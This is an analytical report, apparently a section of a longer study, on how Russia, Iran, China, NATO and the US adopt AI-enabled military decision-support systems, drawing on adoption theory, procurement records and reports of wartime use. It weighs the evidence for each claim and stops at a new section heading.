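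Which states do well depends on whether an innovation demands more money or more organizational change. Rich armed forces can stay ahead by buying an expensive innovation that fits their existing habits. But the leading power may fall behind a rival that has less to give up when an innovation is cheap but disrupts careers and routines. A state that cannot meet the requirements may look for an alternative, such as an alliance with a state that can.

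The history of the aircraft carrier shows how much a military's organisation matters. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) recounts that the British navy invented the carrier in 1918 but at first wanted its aircraft mainly to spot targets for its battleships, which it used better than any other navy. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and turned the carrier into a floating airfield that could attack on its own. The Soviet Union tried for decades to adopt carrier warfare and failed.

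In the same article, Horowitz applies the theory to AI and expects hardware to spread more slowly than software, and purely military technology more slowly than technology with a civilian market. Training an advanced model takes a great deal of computing power, but running it takes far less. In 2018 he left open whether the cost of computing would exclude all but the richest countries and companies. Open-weight releases have since removed much of this barrier for adopters, because the developer pays for the training and the state that downloads the model pays only to run it.

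The theory therefore predicts that many states will soon own decision-support systems, because the software is cheap to copy, but that far fewer will use them well, because it is hard to absorb. Any lasting advantage should come from how forces organise to use the software. Horowitz compares this to 1940, when Germany, Britain and France all had tanks, trucks, radios and aircraft, but Germany had a much better idea of how to use them together.

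The theory also predicts that some uses will spread faster than others. Horowitz considered Project Maven easy to adopt because software that sorts drone footage doesn't threaten any high-status job or change how a military service operates. Software that coordinates a battle is harder to adopt because it requires new specialties and promoting people who understand both operations and algorithms. The American record so far fits this prediction, since the tools for picking targets are in wide use while much of the planning software exists only as a proposal.

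One weakness of the theory is that organisational capital is hard to measure in advance. If an army fails to adopt a system, an analyst can easily say afterwards that it lacked the capital, so the theory can explain any outcome. Horowitz acknowledges this risk for arguments about military culture. He suggests signs that an observer could check beforehand, such as whether an armed force is young, spends heavily on research and defines its main task broadly.

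He also cites Theo Farrell's research on the Irish Army after independence, which found that armed forces often copy the form of stronger ones even when it doesn't suit them. A ministry that copies Maven in this way might build an impressive operations room without changing its approval procedures.

### Why advanced weapons became harder to copy

In *Why China has not Caught up yet* (2018), Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue that weapons have become so much more complex since the second industrial revolution that they are now harder to imitate, even with global trade and cyber espionage. They dispute the assumption, common among international relations scholars, that latecomers have an advantage because they can copy what the leader has already paid to develop. Their two cases are Germany's naval race with Britain between 1890 and 1915 and China's attempts to imitate American stealth fighters.

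The argument rests largely on tacit knowledge, which is skill that people gain from experience and cannot fully write down. Thousands of engineers and workers each hold a small part of it. In an essay for War on the Rocks, a defence website, the Gillis quote former defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors as saying that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen". Stolen designs may also be out of date or leave out how the parts were made. Mauro Gilli told Gady (2019) that tiny mistakes, such as rinsing a new weld with the wrong water, can cause a catastrophe. A perfect component can corrode faster because of the metal in the part next to it. He said that China had worked on jet engines since the 1980s and spent more than $20 billion on them in the previous decade, but its most advanced engines still exploded in ground tests.

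Robert Farley, a specialist in military technology, objected in The Diplomat (2019) that the Gillis say little about the arms trade. This matters for decision support because a state that can buy a finished platform doesn't need to know how to make one.

A stronger reply is that AI draws on civilian technology. Horowitz gives the example of railways, which carried troops but spread around the world because companies wanted to ship goods. Commercial demand also drives the spread of AI, and a model is easier to copy than a railway. A country with the plans for a jet engine still has to learn to cast the turbine blades, but a copied model gives the same answers as the original on suitable hardware, even if its new owner can't train one. Project Ploughshares' *DeepSeek and the reality check for military AI* describes how analysts used to assume that the United States led China by several years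 in military AI. The Chinese company DeepSeek upset that assumption when it released its R1 model in January 2025.

The Gillis' argument therefore seems largely wrong about the model itself, but it applies much better to the rest of the system. Connecting radars, drones and forty-year-old databases, each with its own format, takes the kind of experience they describe, which a state cannot download.

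Civilian technology also has limits in war. Horowitz notes that software for managing a battle may have no commercial counterpart, and that military systems need more protection against hacking and false signals. Jon Lindsay, another political scientist, argues in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) that commercial AI succeeds because of favourable institutional conditions, which may be missing in war. For example, a parcel company's scheduling software can rely on an agreed list of addresses and on customers who want their parcels to arrive, whereas an army's enemies hide, move and put out decoys. According to Steckler, Russian and Ukrainian forces use inflatable and plywood copies of weapons, and American marines once fooled an AI camera by hiding in cardboard boxes.

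The Gillis have been partly right about simpler weapons. In 2019 Mauro Gilli said that the earlier alarm about drone wars now looked "surreal". Ukraine now produces hundreds of thousands of drones a month. The United States reverse-engineered Iran's Shahed drone. The copy's manufacturer, which may have as few as fifteen employees, won the contract in 2025, and the drone was flying in combat less than a year later. Cheap weapons with few parts evidently spread quickly. Gilli's other point about drones has held up better. He said that using them in military operations takes communications and other infrastructure that most countries lack, and the same is true of decision support.

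### The barriers inside the US military

The barriers to military AI in the United States suggest that money and technology are not enough, because it has more of both than any likely adopter. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, draws on his own experience and interviews to identify eight barriers: technical problems, cultural inertia, bureaucracy, politics, industrial capacity, testing, integration into units, and human oversight. His case study is autonomous drones, so some of the problems he describes, such as factory capacity and battery weight, have little to do with decision-support tools like targeting platforms. He says that software-only tools are simpler to build and scale but still face technical limits, institutional inertia and integration problems.

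Steckler's best evidence for Horowitz's theory is the Shadow, a reconnaissance drone. In Iraq in 2006, an Army task force paired drones with Apache helicopters, and a former commander says this raised mission success from 80 percent to as much as 95 percent. In 2014 the Army began experimenting with Apaches and Shadows under one command, but only as a stopgap while it retired its old scout helicopters, and it treated the drone as an accessory to the Apache. The Shadow was slow to launch and couldn't fly in some weather that the Apache could handle. Some units deployed without their Shadows, yet the programme continued until 2025. A former operator told Steckler that aviation units saw the drone as "just a liability", although infantry units had valued it for reconnaissance.

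The Shadow was growing obsolete, so the organisation was only part of the problem. But the Army spent more than a decade on an arrangement that didn't work, even though it had the money, the aircraft and an early success to copy. Steckler blames a culture that rewards officers for reporting success and gives junior leaders few ways to report failure. He has unusual knowledge of the programme because he served in a squadron that won an award partly for its commitment to it. However, one programme cannot show how common the problem is.

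The study contains less evidence about decision support itself. A defence official told Steckler that in 2024, during the Navy's fighting with the Houthis in Yemen, a warship's captain delayed installing an available AI software update because of uncertainty about using the system in combat. Steckler takes this as a sign of missing doctrine and training, but the captain may also have been right to wait, since a missile campaign is a bad time to learn new software.

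Maven spread more easily. Steckler attributes its use in Iran to decisions by the Pentagon and a central command, which didn't require hundreds of subordinate units to change how they fight. This roughly matches what Horowitz predicted in 2018 and suggests that other states could also get a targeting platform working in one headquarters long before their whole army can use it.

Steckler's findings support Gillis on integration. In Ukraine, engineers need hours to make fast-changing AI software run on drones built by different workshops using different methods. Ukraine's computing network, which combines Western cloud services, domestic data centres and computers near the front, is already under strain as the army uses more AI for targeting.

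It is unclear how far the American experience applies to smaller states. A small army has fewer offices that can block a purchase and fewer old systems to connect. But it also has fewer engineers and may depend on a foreign supplier for repairs. Steckler's study covers only one country, so it can't show which of these differences matters more.

Steckler expects a major war to remove political and bureaucratic obstacles first, then cultural resistance once commanders see what they lose by using old methods. Ukrainian leaders initially resisted small piloted drones, but accepted them because they would otherwise have lost more territory. Ukraine also cut its approval time for unmanned systems, which had been one to two years, to as little as two weeks. Steckler doubts that urgency can help as much with integration or the hardest technical problems.

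Fast approval is also riskier for decision support than for cheap drones. A soldier told Steckler that if new equipment fails, "we simply stop using it". This works when a drone crashes in front of its pilot, but a headquarters that strikes the wrong building on its software's advice may not find out for weeks and may keep using the software in the meantime.

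## How Russia and Iran adopt these systems

Russia began working on automated command about two decades before its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, which draws on Russian military journals, official statements and more than 150 Telegram channels. Russia wanted a single digital system to connect sensors, headquarters and weapons, from small units up to the national leadership. The Defence Ministry began by writing standards for terminology, data and communications. In 2013 it adopted Astra Linux, a Russian operating system built on open-source code, so that its command systems would depend less on Microsoft Windows.

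The Unified Tactical-Level Control System was meant to bring this plan to the battlefield by using secure radios and onboard computers to give each unit a live picture of the fighting. The army reportedly used it in its Kavkaz exercises in 2016, and it reached production by 2018. Reports from the field then described unreliable data links, uneven integration between units and little resistance to jamming.

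CSIS blames organisation more than technology. The ministry relies on Soviet-era state institutes, which are good at designing missiles and jamming equipment but slow to develop software. They survey users' needs before writing a program, still doing much of this with paper questionnaires, and developers often start work before the answers are complete. Several bodies own parts of the data, and nobody is clearly responsible for keeping it consistent. In Horowitz's terms, Russia lacked organisational capital, and its standards and operating system did not make up for that.

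### What the war in Ukraine changed

Russian soldiers filled the gap with civilian apps. They marked targets and shared coordinates on AlpineQuest, a navigation app for hikers, and streamed drone video and coordinated attacks over Discord, a chat service for gamers. Both were easy to use but insecure. In early 2025 a version of AlpineQuest with hidden spyware spread among Russian troops and sent out their locations, contacts and files. The Russian government had banned Discord in 2024, which disrupted its own units' coordination, but many kept using it through VPNs.

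Drones also changed what command software had to do. Colonel Sergey Ishtuganov, deputy head of Russia's Unmanned Systems Forces, said in an interview that drones now carry out up to 80 percent of fire missions. CSIS estimates that Russian forces strike roughly 300 targets a day. This is not far below the American average in Iran, but the Russian figure includes armoured vehicles and fortified positions that cheap drones can reach, so the two counts measure very different efforts.

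The best-documented Russian tool from the war is Glaz/Groza ("eye" and "thunderstorm"), which connects drones to artillery. A drone pilot who spots a Ukrainian mortar puts the crosshair on it and taps once. Glaz, which runs on the drone's remote control, works out the mortar's coordinates from the drone's flight data and sends them to a teammate's tablet. Groza, the program on the tablet, uses stored firing tables to calculate the range and how far the gun crew must turn and raise the barrel. An officer passes these figures to the crew. When the first round lands, the pilot moves the crosshair to the point of impact, and Groza corrects the aim.

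CSIS writes that Glaz/Groza cut the time from detection to impact from hours to a few minutes, but gives no measurements. The improvement is plausible because the older method relied on voice reports and manual map work. However, none of the steps needs machine learning, because the pilot finds and identifies the mortar and the remaining steps use only geometry and tables. Glaz/Groza is therefore good evidence that Russia has sped up its targeting, but not that it has used AI to do so.

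An unknown developer created the software in 2023. Units received trial versions in early 2024, and by August 2025 drone crews and artillery batteries were using the software routinely. Russian drone crews often jam each other by accident, so a newer module lets units reserve radio frequencies. The Mikhailovskaya artillery academy now teaches the system, and a volunteer-run drone school includes it in a ten-day course.

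Russian volunteers and civilian engineers often built a tool before the army adopted it, whereas the Pentagon started Maven itself and brought companies into it. C2COE, a NATO-linked centre that studies command and control, observes that the Russian army does not spread lessons systematically but can scale up quickly once it finds something that helps greatly.

### What Russia has fielded and what it has announced

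Defence Minister Andrei Belousov announced a larger system, Svod, in August 2025. It is supposed to give officers from platoon level up a shared view of maps, weather, satellite images and the situation on the ground and in the air. In December, according to the Russian news site www1.ru (2025), Belousov called a combat trial in the "Center" group of forces successful and said that all groups would receive Svod in phases by September 2026. The Ukrainian outlet 112.ua adds that battalions of the 2nd and 41st Combined Arms Armies would be the first users, in April. Both accounts predate the planned April rollout, so they are evidence of a trial and a schedule but not of deployment. CSIS could not establish whether Svod is a new design or a reworking of earlier projects that failed.

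| System | Purpose | Status | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glaz/Groza | Turns drone sightings into artillery fire | Routine use by August 2025 | Independent research in Russian open sources |
| Svod | Shared picture for tactical units | Combat trial in 2025, wider rollout planned for 2026 | Statements by the defence minister, press reports |
| Drone strike database | Stores video, strike results and pilots' performance | Working version shown in August 2025 | Ministry video that is probably partly propaganda |
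| Platform-GNS | Toolkit for building image-recognition models | Available free to defence firms and the ministry | Independent research |
| Astra-M | Map and coordination tool resembling Ukraine's Delta | Uncertain | Ukrainian military sources |
| Forecasting tool for commanders | Predicts losses and the pace of an advance, compares courses of action | Concept | Russian military journals |

Of the uses listed in the table, forecasting is the closest to the planning tools that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco proposed for American forces, and it too is mostly a proposal. Russian military writers insist that the commander would still make the decision.

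Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) reports that both sides in Ukraine use AI to process data and select targets. Russian assessments put image and signal recognition at levels 6 to 9 on the nine-level scale engineers use to rate a technology's maturity, and language processing at levels 1 to 3, which means early research. The weakness in language matters because Russian commanders and their staffs spend more than 55 percent of their planning time drafting, presenting and approving documents.

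Russia could narrow this gap with open-weight models. CSIS writes in its summary that Russian developers already adapt Mistral, Qwen and LLaMA for military use. But much of its evidence on language models comes from civilian job advertisements, and it only forecasts their wider military use. It reports that the armed forces had no certified language tool in operation. It seems that Russian engineers have the models and the skills, but that the public evidence does not yet show a headquarters relying on them.

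Russian military scholars wrote in early 2025 that their army was 1.5 to 2 years behind Ukraine in software for managing drones. Their claim deserves more weight than most Russian claims because they were admitting a weakness, although scholars who want money for a programme also have a reason to stress the gap.

### Data from the front

The war gives Russia labelled data on its enemy's equipment, the component that a state can least easily buy. In mid-2025 Belousov ordered a single database of the losses that drones inflict. In the ministry's video from August, staff at the "Center" group's command post showed him software that automatically collects reports from drone crews. A related system links each pilot's footage to a personal number, which lets instructors see whether the pilot is improving and makes it harder for crews to claim hits they did not make. The footage then goes into training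 sets for AI models.

If the system works as the video suggests, it could also help with an old problem in Soviet-style command, where subordinates tell their superiors what they want to hear. A model trained on invented hits would get worse at recognising real ones.

Theft is another source. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a hacking group whose methods match Russian state espionage and which used Claude to automate much of its work. The group copied whole mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components. It also stole the development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the product was built and who supplied its parts. Anthropic could directly see the group's activity on its service, so this is stronger evidence than an anonymous briefing, though outsiders cannot inspect the records.

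Anthropic also found a small team of Russian freelancers who trained an image classifier on Ukrainian combat footage from the internet. They were building a drone swarm designed as an autonomous weapon. The team claimed to have funding from the Defence Ministry and two state funds, but Anthropic could not verify this. The case suggests that a few civilians can now do some of the labelling and programming that a defence institute used to do.

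### Chips, foreign links and rigid command

In late December 2025 the Kremlin finalised an armaments programme for 2027 to 2036 that calls for AI in areas including command systems, air defence, communications and strategic nuclear forces. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI*, the government regards dependence on foreign AI as unacceptable but unavoidable in the short term, and relies on smuggled Western hardware. The programme is a plan for the next decade, so it is weak evidence of what units have today. For nuclear forces in particular, "integration" could mean anything from sorting maintenance records to analysing warnings of an attack.

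Anthropic reports that a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to find intermediaries in mainland China and Hong Kong who could supply European products. The manager's emails hid the final customer, but briefings to the director described buying through third countries as a way around European controls. The goods included German magnetometers and wafers for solar cells, not AI processors, so the case shows the method but not how many chips Russia obtains this way. Each extra intermediary adds a markup and another chance of failure, so sanctions probably slow Russia and raise its costs without cutting off its supply.

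Russia also depends on foreign services. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* reports that Russia stepped up its air attacks on Ukrainian logistics in January 2026, mainly after its developers began fitting Starlink satellite terminals to drones at scale. The terminals extended the drones' range and let them threaten supply routes farther behind the front. But Starlink belongs to an American company that can disconnect the terminals, whereas a supplier cannot disconnect a model once it has been downloaded.

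The army's own habits may be a greater obstacle. According to a Forbes analysis relayed by the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media, Svod is meant to compensate for slow, top-down decisions and a shortage of experienced junior officers. Software can help an inexperienced lieutenant see where the enemy is, but if every strike still needs a colonel's approval, most of the time saved will be lost waiting for it. A general who can see every platoon on a screen may also be tempted to command it directly. C2COE says the rollout also depends on production capacity, the number of people the army can train, and communications that survive attack.

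Russia's timetable also limits how much of this the war in Iran can explain. Svod had been in development since 2024, the order for the database came in mid-2025, and the armaments programme was complete two months before the first American strikes. Major General Illia Pavlenko, a former deputy head of Ukraine's defence intelligence, also attributes Russia's reorganisation of its army to its experience in Ukraine, according to Militarnyi's *Focus on Drones and Ground Forces*. Evidence of a demonstration effect from Iran would require Moscow to have changed these plans after February 2026, for example by moving money from tactical tools to a theatre-wide platform like Maven.

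### What Iran had before the war

Ali Khamenei ordered a national AI strategy in 2021, but sanctions left Iran short of money and technology for it. Rear Admiral Alireza Tangsiri, who led the navy of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, nonetheless promoted AI-enhanced missiles and said that the Guards had built unmanned boats and submarines that could attack a chosen target and return by themselves. State media reported that air defences in a naval exercise in December 2025 used AI to identify targets much faster than usual. *AI Has Enhanced Iran's Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (2026), a study by the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, collects these claims and notes that nobody has independently confirmed Iran's use of AI on the battlefield.

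Most of the claims are about guidance inside a weapon, and only the air-defence claim comes close to decision support. All of the claims come from officials who wanted to deter an attack.

The evidence is better for a data system that Iran uses against its own citizens. Anthropic found two units with links to Iranian security agencies that were using Claude to extend a case-management system called Arman. Its files hold a person's national ID, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, and provincial offices send data to a central store. One unit claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in a year. Iran therefore has some practice in combining records from many offices, a task that Russia's military institutes have struggled with. But unlike files on people, which change slowly, a targeting map needs fresh data from radars and drones that the enemy is trying to destroy.

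### The claim that Iran used commercial AI to find American bases

Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* claims that Iran "reportedly recently used commercial AI models to find and target U.S. bases" but does not name who reported this. Two earlier reports each match half of the claim, which may well be a combination of the two.

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that a user with links to Iran had built a program with help from Claude, its commercial AI model, that gathered public information and compiled it into targeting handbooks on US naval forces in the region. The material included names from the captions of military photographs, the transponder codes of ships and aircraft, scripts for searching commercial satellite images, and a list of websites that reveal naval movements. Anthropic banned the account and informed the US government. It did not name an Iranian agency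 as the user or connect the handbooks to any attack.

Anthropic blocks access to Claude from Iran, but this did not stop the Iranian user. CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military* notes that people can get around the block with a VPN and a foreign phone number. Anthropic also tested what models can contribute to such work, and *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) concludes that they could do some tasks that previously only scarce, highly trained experts could do. It is therefore plausible that the user got real help, but the tests cannot show how good these handbooks were.

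A handbook is also of limited use against a moving ship. A destroyer at 20 knots covers about 37 kilometres in an hour, so an hour after a sighting it could be anywhere in a circle of roughly 4,300 square kilometres. Iran would need a newer sighting to fire at it. The handbook might still help an analyst recognise the ship or know where to look for it.

The other report is more serious than the one about an air base, which does not move. On 5 April 2026 the Australian broadcaster ABC reported that US Defense Intelligence Agency officials believed the Guards were using data from MizarVision, a Chinese company, to plan missile and drone attacks. According to VietNamNet's *Vệ tinh AI Trung Quốc giúp Iran săn lùng căn cứ Mỹ*, which summarises ABC's story, the company published high-resolution satellite images on which AI had labelled aircraft, shelters, fuel depots, radars and troop concentrations.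 The images carried geographic data that made them easier to load into a command system. In effect, Iran got the satellite imagery, the use of a trained vision model and the initial image analysis from outside.

ABC's report relays an intelligence statement from one side of the war, and the officials have not made their evidence public. Later coverage repeats the report indirectly. Dagens' *Chinese AI helps Iran target US troops with deadly precision*, for example, cites the Romanian outlet Digi24, which cites ABC. China's Foreign Ministry called the reports sensationalistic and said that such imagery comes from open sources and follows normal market practice. Both accounts could be true, since a company can legally publish labelled images and the Guards can download them.

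The experts in Dagens' account also disagree on how fresh the images were. Ryan Fedasiuk, an American analyst, spoke of "real-time battlefield information", while Gus McLachlan, a retired Australian general, warned about any object that stays in one place for 24 hours. McLachlan's version seems more likely for images that a company collects, labels and publishes. A day's delay would matter little when targeting a fuel depot but a great deal when targeting a mobile air-defence launcher. McLachlan also cited the accuracy of a hit on an American E-3 radar aircraft. A labelled image can show a missile crew where an aircraft is parked, but the missile's guidance determines how close it lands.

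Other press reports concern satellite imagery and contain little about AI. *Chinese sources gave satelite imagery to Iran for strikes on US bases*, in The Jerusalem Post, cites a Wall Street Journal report that Iran obtained pictures from Chinese sources before a strike that killed three American servicemen. *Iran reportedly used Russian satellites to target US bases in Middle East*, in the same newspaper, cites a CNN report that Iran may have used Russian satellite images. These reports make it fairly likely that Iran had foreign help in finding bases, but they do not show that an Iranian officer asked a commercial chatbot where the bases were.

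### What Iran can get while under attack

Iran has to adopt new technology while repairing what it has lost. American forces struck more than 2,000 command-and-control targets in the first 38 days of the war, according to a White House count cited in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Nobody outside Iran knows how many it has since rebuilt or replaced. Even so, the losses give Iran reason to prefer components it can use without building anything at home, such as a labelled image or a model that runs on a single computer. Secure networks and experienced staff are much harder to replace during a war.

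Russia appears to be the main source of military technology. The Wall Street Journal reported that it gave Iran parts for modified Shahed drones with better communication, navigation and targeting, along with tactical advice. The Economist described a confidential ten-page proposal in which Russia offered drones that jamming could not stop, some with Starlink terminals, and training to use them, but the proposal does not show that Russia delivered any of this. Pictures said to come from Dubai on 4 March showed drone wreckage with markings from a Russian factory, but nobody has confirmed where the pictures were taken.

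It is less certain whether the help included AI. In June 2025 Ukrainian intelligence examined a Shahed that Russia had used over the Sumy region and found an Nvidia Jetson computer and a thermal camera, which let the drone recognise a target without satellite navigation. This evidence is physical, but it comes from a party to that war. Recorded Future found no comparable public examination of a drone that Iran launched between 28 February and 1 June 2026. A transfer of this technology could also reduce Iran's need for decision support. A drone that can find a radar by itself in the last seconds of flight can work from less exact coordinates, so Iran could use a cruder target list.

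Tactics may be easier to transfer than hardware. In April a Ukrainian air force colonel, Yuriy Cherevashenko, said Russia was using AI to produce new flight plans for its drones. Russian advisers could pass such plans to Iran in a briefing or a file. Recorded Future considers such a transfer plausible but has no confirmation that any Iranian attack used one of these plans.

Commercial supply is less dependable. The satellite company Planet Labs said the US government had asked all imagery providers to withhold pictures of the conflict zone indefinitely. The request did not bind MizarVision, but it made it harder for Iran to check its own strikes. A Russian drone crew can often film the result of an attack and send the footage to a database. Iran fires many of its weapons at bases hundreds of kilometres away, and without recent images it may not learn which ones hit. Iran therefore gets much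 less usable training data from its war than Russia does.

### Imitation or counter-strategy

Russia follows Ukraine's model most closely, and neither Russia nor Iran is building a copy of Maven. CSIS describes Russia's earlier plan as its counterpart to the Pentagon's idea of connecting every sensor and weapon across the services, but Russia has shifted effort from that plan to tools for particular tasks. Svod addresses a need that Delta already meets for Ukrainian troops, and the reported Astra-M looks like Delta. An army is perhaps more likely to copy an enemy it fights every day than a distant power whose campaign it only observes.

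Iran's naval handbooks and its reported use of MizarVision are a modest imitation of the American targeting cycle. They reproduce the steps of finding and prioritising targets with public data and rented software, but without the live network that connects those steps to a weapon. Older methods did most of the harm to American forces and shipping. Recorded Future attributes Iran's main military effects to large salvos of missiles and cheap drones, which can overwhelm air defences, and to its position on the Strait of Hormuz. Iran had also organised the Guards into provincial commands long before this war, so that units could fight on if they lost contact with Tehran. These methods work against an enemy with fast targeting, but Iran did not invent them in response to AI.

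The Guards' public statements during the war are consistent with this. Their announcements of missile attacks stressed massed salvos and a new hypersonic weapon and did not credit AI, a change from previous years. One reason may be that Tangsiri, who had made most of the claims about AI in missiles, died in an Israeli strike on 26 March. Iran could also have used AI without saying so. Wartime announcements are weak evidence of what a general staff has concluded, and Iran's long internet blackouts hide much of the other evidence.

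The Guards and Iran's joint military headquarters mentioned AI only as something to attack, threatening Western technology companies and AI data centres in the Gulf. The Soufan Center's *AI Integration in Operation Epic Fury and Cascading Effects* (2026) reported on 3 March that Iranian strikes had hit a data centre in the United Arab Emirates. This is the clearest sign of a strategy aimed at the infrastructure behind AI. The strikes may not have slowed American targeting, because Central Command's software need not run in a commercial building in the Gulf. Iran may have wanted to frighten investors as much as to disrupt Maven.

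The compiler of the naval handbooks also asked Claude for known security flaws in ships' satellite terminals, communications equipment and industrial controls. An attacker who broke into a terminal could cut off the data that a decision-support system needs, or perhaps feed it false data, with a risk of escalation. Anthropic reports the research but no successful intrusion.

Iran's best-documented use of AI for deception has been to mislead people rather than military systems. Its supporters spread fake images of destroyed American bases and soldiers' funerals, and Recorded Future judges that AI has helped Iran most in this kind of information warfare. Such images may affect American voters, but they can mislead a targeting system only if they enter its data as intelligence.

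A physical deception could be simpler and would need no AI. Iran knows which of its sites the United States struck, and it knows from Minab that American records can be years out of date. Careful planners could compare the strikes with Iran's own old maps to work out which records the Americans had failed to update. They could then leave decoys at the old sites and move launchers to places that have never been on a target list. Faster American software would only make the United States strike the decoys sooner. Whether Iran has tried this is unknown.

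## How China, US allies and other states adopt these systems

China has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, so it cannot collect combat data as Russia does and has to learn from other countries' wars. Its armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), already had a theory of AI in war before 2026. The PLA's 1993 strategy was for high-technology wars, and it later began to prepare for "informationized" wars, in which networks connect sensors, headquarters and weapons. China's 2019 defence white paper described the next stage, "intelligent" warfare, which PLA writers usually call "intelligentized" warfare, as on the horizon.

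AI is meant to work throughout such a network, recognising targets, predicting the enemy's moves, suggesting plans and redirecting data when a headquarters is lost. PLA theorists treat a war as a contest between two such systems. The side that senses, decides and recovers faster should win, so hitting a data link can matter more than sinking a ship. Decision support is central because commanders would choose among options that software draws up from the whole network's data.

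Chinese writers differ on how much would be left to the commander. Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, head of the PLA's Army Engineering University, wrote in *China Military Science* that algorithms should produce optimal plans and AI should automate decisions in real time, according to a Bloomberg story that the Ukrainian site InternetUA carried in August 2026. Articles in the PLA's newspaper are more cautious. Jaehwan Lim, a professor at Aoyama Gakuin University in Japan, found that the number affirming the commander's right to the final decision rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, though the rise may partly reflect more articles about AI in general.

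Lim also argues that the data these systems learn from may be unreliable. The Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, summarising his War on the Rocks article, reports that purges had left only Xi Jinping and a discipline inspector from the 2022 line-up of China's top military commission. Officers who fear punishment may exaggerate their units' readiness, and software trained on their reports would repeat the exaggerations while appearing to confirm them independently. This is plausible, but Lim infers the bad data from the officers' incentives and does not measure it.

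### What Chinese procurement notices show

The best public evidence of what the PLA is buying comes from its own tenders. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul examined thousands of requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024, which sought decision-support systems, data-fusion algorithms and better sensors across every domain of warfare. A contract award is stronger evidence than a request, which shows only what an office wants, because the office has chosen a supplier. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* uses 2,857 AI-related award notices from the same two years, which name 1,560 different winning organisations.

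That is fewer than two notices per winner, so the PLA was spreading its money widely. It may be running many small experiments, some of which will do well. But someone will have to make products from hundreds of suppliers work together, and Russia's institutes failed at that kind of job. The notices do not show that China has anything like Maven, or whether the products worked once delivered. The most secret programmes presumably never appear in public tenders.

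In 2025 the PLA began requiring tools based on DeepSeek's models in some of its procurement documents. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found dozens of these documents over about six months. The PLA had been awarding roughly 700 AI contracts every six months in 2023 and 2024, so they are probably a small part of its AI procurement. One request, described in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, was for a DeepSeek-enabled system to command a group of unmanned vehicles. Recorded Future (2025) judged that the PLA was likely using DeepSeek's models for intelligence work. It also found a patent application from a state-owned defence institute for a military language model trained on intelligence ranging from intercepted signals to reports from human sources, though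 the application doesn't show that the institute built the model.

An open-weight model suits this work because a unit can run it on a closed network without sending secrets to anyone. DeepSeek is also Chinese, which fits Beijing's goal of relying less on Western technology, which it calls "algorithmic sovereignty". The Taipei Times (2025) quotes a US State Department spokesperson who said DeepSeek "has willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence services. The procurement notices are not enough to confirm or refute this, since a contractor can build a military tool on a downloaded model without the developer's help. Hardware limits China's independence. Bloomberg reported that at least seven university laboratories that support the PLA had tried to get advanced Nvidia chips.

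### Chinese readings of the Iran war

In April 2026 the PLA's newspaper called the Iran war a "turning point" and urged the armed forces to adopt AI faster. The commentary, which Liu describes in *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military*, claimed that this was the first war in which AI was used throughout the cycle of operations, from intelligence analysis to strike assessment.

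PLA researchers were more careful in explaining why the American campaign was fast. Breaking Defense's *What China’s PLA says it is learning from the Iran war* (2026) cites Kuang Lasheng of the Academy of Military Science, who gives much of the credit to years of human intelligence, technical collection and rehearsal before the war. He warns that even powerful algorithms produce little of value from outdated information. An officer relying only on Kuang's account might well fund target records before faster software.

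Chinese researchers have also studied the Iranian side. Tian Kaiyuan and Wang Jianfei, from the same academy, stress distributed command, backup headquarters and cheap drones that use up expensive interceptors. Two scholars at China's National Defense University list ports, power stations and data centres as targets whose loss would weaken an enemy's whole system. RSIS's *150 Days of Iran War* (2026) reports that other Chinese analysts saw weaknesses in American leadership and alliances, and that Beijing may become more confident as a result.

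Breaking Defense acknowledges that none of this proves the PLA has changed its doctrine or its purchases. It reports that the war reinforced ideas the researchers already held. Institutes that have recommended AI for years would likely do so again whatever happened in Iran, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence of learning from the war. The warnings about stale data and vulnerable headquarters deserve more attention because they complicate the case for buying AI quickly.

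### NATO buys Maven

NATO took the quickest route and bought a finished platform. On 25 March 2025 its procurement agency, NCIA, concluded a contract with Palantir for a version of Maven called MSS NATO. NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025) reports that the purchase took only six months from the first statement of requirements, making it one of the fastest in the alliance's history. It was fast partly because NATO held no competition. Rozouvan's *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven* reports that allies agreed to a single supplier and that Maven was already active in nine NATO nations.

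The contract equips Allied Command Operations, which runs NATO's military headquarters, but not the national armies. Installation took longer than the purchase. Staff at the Joint Warfare Centre in Norway trained on the system in August 2025. By March 2026 two headquarters, in Belgium and the Netherlands, had it, and Vice Admiral Morley told Janes that NATO was "at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us". On 22 June 2026, about fifteen months after the contract, the system reached what NATO calls full technical operational capability, according to the NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026). NATO's security board also cleared it for the alliance's classified network.

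This is strong evidence that NATO has a working system, but much weaker evidence that the system improves decisions at its headquarters. The Joint Warfare Centre reports that the system automated the exercise's script and the simulated enemy's responses, which is useful for training but is not targeting. According to RTVI's *НАТО внедрило систему ИИ Palantir для слежения за ВС РФ*, a Russian summary that gives no measurements, the Times reported that the platform cuts decision times from hours to minutes.

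### What a supplier can take back

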